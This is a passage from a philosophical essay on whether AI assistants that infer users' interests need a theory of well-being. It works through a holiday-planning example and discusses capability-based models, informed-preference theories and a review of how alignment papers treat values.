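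Their own filter is open to the same charge. On one view they describe, values are criteria of choice that are "constitutive of living well". A system that adopted this view would keep aims that are integral to flourishing and exclude those that are merely a means to something else, such as acquiring wealth, which is their example. This combines a question about a person's mind, whether she wants money only for what it buys, with a question about what is good, whether having money is part of living well. The two questions can have different answers.

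A miser may want money for its own sake. His aim passes the psychological test, since it is not a means to anything, but most people would say that it fails the other test. A rule about form could not exclude it, because it has the same form as a collector's love of paintings. To exclude it, a designer has to judge that hoarding is no part of a good life, which is the kind of outside norm that Edelman and colleagues find in the economists' filters. They also hope to separate tastes and fads from things "most people would recognize as legitimate values", such as love and responsibility. This resembles Hausman's appeal to platitudes and is a modest assumption about the content of values.

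They could avoid the charge by using only the psychological test, and the miser's love of money would count as one of his values. But the same distinction would also weaken their case against the economists. Discounting the woman's request because the lake is closed requires a fact about the lake, but discounting a choice because it comes from addiction may require much more.

A similar distinction applies to the argument about integrity. The interviewer has to know that people care about integrity and what it involves, but she doesn't have to think they are right to care. A market researcher can write excellent questions about status while believing that status is worthless. Integrity is a thick concept, so the interviewer may need some feeling for why people admire it before she can recognise it in new cases. Even so, she needs a psychological theory of what people value, not a theory of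 what makes their lives go well.

### Describing motives and leaving benefit out

Under the third strategy, the assistant would infer what the woman is trying to secure, look for an option that secures it, and make no claim about whether she will be better off. Economics offers a precedent. Hersch points out that economic theory does not itself need to link preferences with well-being. Policy-makers need the link only when they want to promote well-being, and a government that only wanted to carry out the will of the people could do without it. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, mentions welfare economists who say they use "welfare" only as a technical term for a person's preference ranking.

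Respect for autonomy would give the developers of such an assistant a reason to serve people's motives without any view of what makes their lives go well. Some motives are dangerous, so the developers would probably add a rule against helping with serious self-harm, and such a rule usually reflects a view about what is bad for people. But they could state the rule separately, as a limit on what the assistant will do. The assistant then wouldn't have to pretend that a person who wants to hurt herself really wants something else, and users could dispute either the rule or the interpretation without disputing the other.

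Developers who use this strategy also can't justify claiming that an arrangement was good for someone. If the woman has a wonderful week in the canoe, they can report only that she got what she was after. To advertise that their assistant improves people's lives, they would need to rely on one of the other strategies or adopt a theory of well-being.

### Adopting a theory openly

Some researchers prefer to define benefit explicitly. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) criticise models of assistance that represent only the goal a user has set. A machine could satisfy such a model by helping with something trivial, and the model would have no information about the user's rights or well-being. London and Heidari instead use the capability approach of Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which judges how people are doing by what they are able to do and be.

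In their model, three things determine the ways of living open to a person: her resources, such as money; her own characteristics, such as strength and skill; and the society around her, including its roads and customs. An AI system can help by changing any of them. London and Heidari then assess each way of living, *b*, by two standards:

- *r*(*b*) records how far it gives her each of a set of basic capabilities. Nussbaum's list has ten, including bodily health, affiliation, play and living with other species. Everyone is entitled to a minimum level of each.
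- *v*(*b*) records how well it serves each of her own considered goals. This is a list of scores with no total, so one way of living is better than another only if it scores at least as well on every goal and better on at least one.

Suppose the woman's goals are to spend time in nature and to be close to her brother, and that each holiday scores from 0 to 3 on each goal.

| Holiday | Nature | Brother | Is another holiday better? |
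|---|---|---|---|
| Camping alone | 3 | 0 | No |
| Staying at her brother's city flat | 0 | 3 | No |
| A coach tour | 1 | 0 | Yes, camping alone |

The model doesn't rank camping against the city flat. If the assistant finds a lakeside cabin with room for both of them, scoring 3 for nature and 2 for her brother, the cabin is better than camping alone, and the flat is still available. London and Heidari would call this a meaningful benefit, because it improves on an option she had good reason to choose without taking away anything comparable. A second coach tour would be a weak benefit at most. Their example of a weak benefit is a smart speaker that saves people from reaching for their phones to play music.

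The basic capabilities depend on a view about what everyone needs. London and Heidari defend the minimum levels by appeal to an interest they think all people share, in being free to form, pursue and revise a plan of life. That view is less controversial than a complete theory of well-being, but an observer still couldn't learn it from the woman's request. The model also uses a corrected version of her own goals. *v* stands for well-informed, considered goals, and choosing against them in an important matter counts as "a breakdown in agency". Infante and colleagues would presumably ask how anyone knows that a person has such goals, though *v* is easier to believe in than an inner rational agent because it need not rank everything.

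The two standards can conflict, as when someone who finds fulfilment in her job works such long hours that she has no time for play. London and Heidari would respect her choice as long as she was free to work less. They allow paternalism only in rare cases, such as when a man who means to go uptown is absorbed in conversation and boards a downtown train, and a friend pulls him off. The friend must know what the man would choose by his own considered values, the man must be unaware of a fact that would change his mind, there must be no way to tell him in time, and the means must be proportionate.

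None of these conditions mentions the ten capabilities. London and Heidari have an explicit theory of what everyone needs, yet their case for overriding someone depends on what that person is trying to do. They also suggest that society might reasonably prohibit climbing steep mountains without safety gear under the same conditions. A climber who knows and accepts the danger does not seem to meet the second condition.

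The model is a way of judging assistance and doesn't explain how to learn a person's goals. London and Heidari treat *v* as given, and say they do not intend anyone to turn the model into software that checks compliance automatically.

In *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that companies include in their products at least one opt-in mode trained and tested for long-term well-being instead of immediate approval. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them, and could always overrule it.

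Anderson and colleagues define well-being broadly, as how far an interaction supports a person's longer-term functioning and life outcomes. They say that they "do not require commitment to any single philosophical doctrine", and suggest measuring outcomes such as less regret, progress towards goals, better self-regulation, better relationships and more accurate beliefs.

Hersch's objection applies to this list as much as to Hausman's evidence. Suppose the woman's brother finds her visits exhausting but has told her that he loves them. A coach that helped her see the truth would make her beliefs more accurate, but it might damage the relationship and leave her regretting that she had asked. Whether training rewards the coach for this depends on the weight given to each outcome, and whoever sets those weights is in effect taking a position on well-being. Letting users opt in makes that position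 easier to accept but not neutral.

Fumagalli does defend a theory of well-being, on which a person is well off to the extent that her informed preferences are satisfied. His requirements for these preferences are weaker than Harsanyi's. They are the preferences she can form from accurate, even if incomplete, information and careful judgement. They may be somewhat incomplete or inconsistent, and how much information they require can vary with the person and the choice.

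Fumagalli argues that this version withstands five objections that defeat more demanding versions. These include the doubts about whether there is an inner rational agent and whether anyone could reconstruct the preferences, and the objection that such theories rest on dubious normative commitments. Critics have called the ideas of complete information and unlimited cognition "inescapably normative". Fumagalli's version requires less, so it doesn't need to define complete information, but someone still has to decide how much information is enough.

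The woman's preference is not well informed if she doesn't know that the lake is closed. It is less clear whether she also needs to have heard of walking holidays in Norway. One answer is that she needs any information that bears on what she is after, but then the theory depends on a reading of her interests. Another is that she needs whatever would lead her to choose what is better for her, in which case the theory depends on some other view of what is good. The first answer is more attractive, and it implies that a developer who adopts Fumagalli's theory must infer interests before applying it. If she is going purely for her brother's sake, the theory also faces the problem of Parfit's stranger.

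### How often researchers leave the choice unstated

Few researchers who train AI systems on human preferences are this explicit. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews how alignment papers treat human values. The team, which includes researchers at Google, started from four highly cited papers on learning from human preferences and feedback. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite these four, and kept 94 in which value alignment was a central concern. Two team members read each paper and answered the same questions about it.

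| What the reviewers judged | Share of the 94 papers | How often reviewers agreed on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |
| Does not refer to a specific group whose values count | 91% | 80% |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51% |

The exact figures are uncertain. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85%, but the rates they list for individual questions average about 70%. When most papers get the same answer, two reviewers will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.47 for the question about preferences and only 0.22 for whether a paper defines values. The result about static values is very unreliable because the reviewers disagreed about half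 the time.

The sample also favours the main finding, because papers that cite work on learning from preferences are likely to use preferences. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that utility maximisation is built into reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their figures describe one large branch of alignment research up to 2024. Other reviewers have had a similar impression of the wider field. *Understanding the process of human-AI value alignment*, a review of 172 articles, notes that researchers often use the phrase "value alignment" imprecisely. IEAI (2026), an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, observes that most widely deployed systems rest on the assumption that behaviour that matches people's preferences will also match their values.

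Smart and colleagues argue that anyone who optimises for preferences is committed to the view that values are individual, static and reducible to a single scale. This goes too far. A developer might train on preferences because she thinks satisfying them is what makes a life go well, because she treats them as evidence of what does, or because she wants to give people what they are after and has no view about their well-being. Developers with any of these reasons could use the same training method, so unless a developer states her reason, a reader can't tell what would count as a failure. A user who gets what she wanted and is worse off for it is a counterexample to the first position, an expected error on the second and no problem on the third.

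A paper can state briefly whose preferences it relies on. Smart and colleagues quote one of their four starting papers, in which Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values. By contrast, Leike and colleagues claimed in 2018 that their approach was agnostic about ethical paradigms, provided people could supply enough feedback. But people have to use some standard to make the judgements they give as feedback.

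### Where a view of the good enters

A system that infers interests takes several steps, which depend on different kinds of assumptions. Some steps need only facts. Others need a norm of reasoning, such as the norm against choosing means that one knows will fail. A view of the good is a further claim about what is worth having or what benefits a person.

| Step | What it needs | How a view of the good can slip in |
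|---|---|---|
| Listing candidate interests | Facts about what people pursue | The designer leaves out motives she thinks unworthy |
| Correcting beliefs | Facts about the options and a minimal norm about means and ends | She picks facts in order to change a person's aims |
| Modelling error | Psychology and norms of reasoning | She calls a choice a mistake because it is bad for the person |
| Weighing interests | Facts about how much the person cares, where such facts exist | She fills the gaps with her own priorities |
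| Deciding when to stop asking "why?" | Facts about which substitutes the person would accept | She keeps asking until the only answer left is "a good life" |

Using a theory of well-being to list possible interests would make the system worse at understanding people. Nussbaum's ten capabilities, for example, would cover the woman's love of the outdoors and her concern for her brother. But she may want to go to this lake because her cousin once caught a huge pike there and still talks about it. Rivalry is not on Nussbaum's list, and neither are spite and vanity, though all three explain a good deal of what people ask for. As in the taxi example, an interest missing from the list can't become more probable, whatever the woman says.

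Correcting the woman's belief about the lake is almost as innocent. It relies on a norm that hardly anyone disputes, that someone who learns a plan will fail has reason to drop it. But the assistant can't tell her everything. If it mentions the evidence that fish feel pain, the designer may have chosen this fact because it bears on an aim she already has, or in the hope of giving her a new one. She would read the same sentence in either case, so one can't tell from the sentence whether a view of the good influenced the choice.

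The step that models error needs further assumptions about how a person goes wrong, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that her behaviour can't supply them. These assumptions need not be about well-being. For example, the assumption that people pursue their aims with moderate competence is about how minds work, and evidence from outside their choices could support it. What counts as a mistake depends on norms of reasoning. These norms can be controversial, since it is debatable whether the woman makes a mistake if she pays double to fish where her father taught her, but they aren't claims about what benefits her.

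Interpreters most easily bring in a view of what benefits a person when they attribute weakness of will. Hersch describes a smoker who knows that smoking is bad for him but continues because his will is weak. If he opposes the next cigarette even as he lights it, facts about him are enough to call it a lapse, as in the cafeteria example. But if he is untroubled and an interpreter calls it a lapse because lungs matter more than cigarettes, she is making a judgement about what is good for him.

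Weighing interests is harder to keep neutral, because there may be no fact about how much each one matters to the person. The assistant can learn something from what the woman has given up before. If she once turned down a beautiful lake to stay near her brother, he probably matters more to her than the scenery. But like the person choosing between three flats, she may never have settled how much scenery she would give up to be nearer to him. A travel assistant can then show her the options and let her choose. A video service that has to play something next can't leave the choice to the viewer in that way, so its default will reflect somebody's priorities.

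Brian Barry gives the example of a heavy drinker who wins a fortune and may also want to keep his job and his family. An interpreter needs no view of what is good for him to list all his interests, or to warn him that the money will help him drink but threaten his job and his family. She needs such a view only if she says that the job and the family are what he really wants, even though he has never put them first.

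The last step matters most for neutrality. Suppose the assistant asks the woman why she wants to fish, and she says she likes to be by the water. Asked why again, she says it calms her. Asked why she wants to be calm, she says she is happier that way. Each answer allows more substitutes for fishing. If the assistant stops at fishing, it treats a means as an end and will never suggest the canoe. If it stops at calm, it might offer her a meditation class in her home town. If it goes on to happiness, nearly anything could qualify, including a puppy or a new job, and to choose among them the assistant would need a theory of happiness, which its developers were trying to do without.

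London and Heidari's model suggests where to stop. They observe that fishing may be part of a good life for one person, while for another it is only one of many ways to connect with nature. The assistant can find out which by offering substitutes:

- a canoe on the same lake, where she can't fish;
- a well-stocked river beside a motorway;
- the meditation class.

If she would gladly take the canoe and has no interest in the other two, she wants something like quiet water. "Fishing" describes that interest too narrowly and "calm" too broadly, although she gave both answers sincerely. Quiet water may make her happier, but she did not ask to be made happy by whatever means. The right description is the one that fits the facts about what she would accept and refuse.

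The test is imperfect because the designer chooses which substitutes to offer, and the woman may accept the canoe only out of politeness. She may also have several reasons, and a single chain of questions would not reveal them all. If she wants quiet water and her brother's company, she might turn down a solitary canoe trip for a reason that has nothing to do with fishing. But these are ordinary difficulties in finding out what someone wants, and a theory of well-being would not remove them.

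In some cases the chain does end in the person's own good. Suppose the woman writes instead, "I have a week off in June. What would be best for me?" The assistant can't serve her interest here without some idea of what benefits her. It can use her own idea, even if it doesn't share it, by asking which weeks she remembers as good ones and what made them good. A platitude may be enough if she has just been ill and needs rest. But she may say that she has no idea what a good week would be and wants the assistant's opinion. Its recommendation will then rest on a view of what is good for her, and the assistant's developers should be able to say what that view is.
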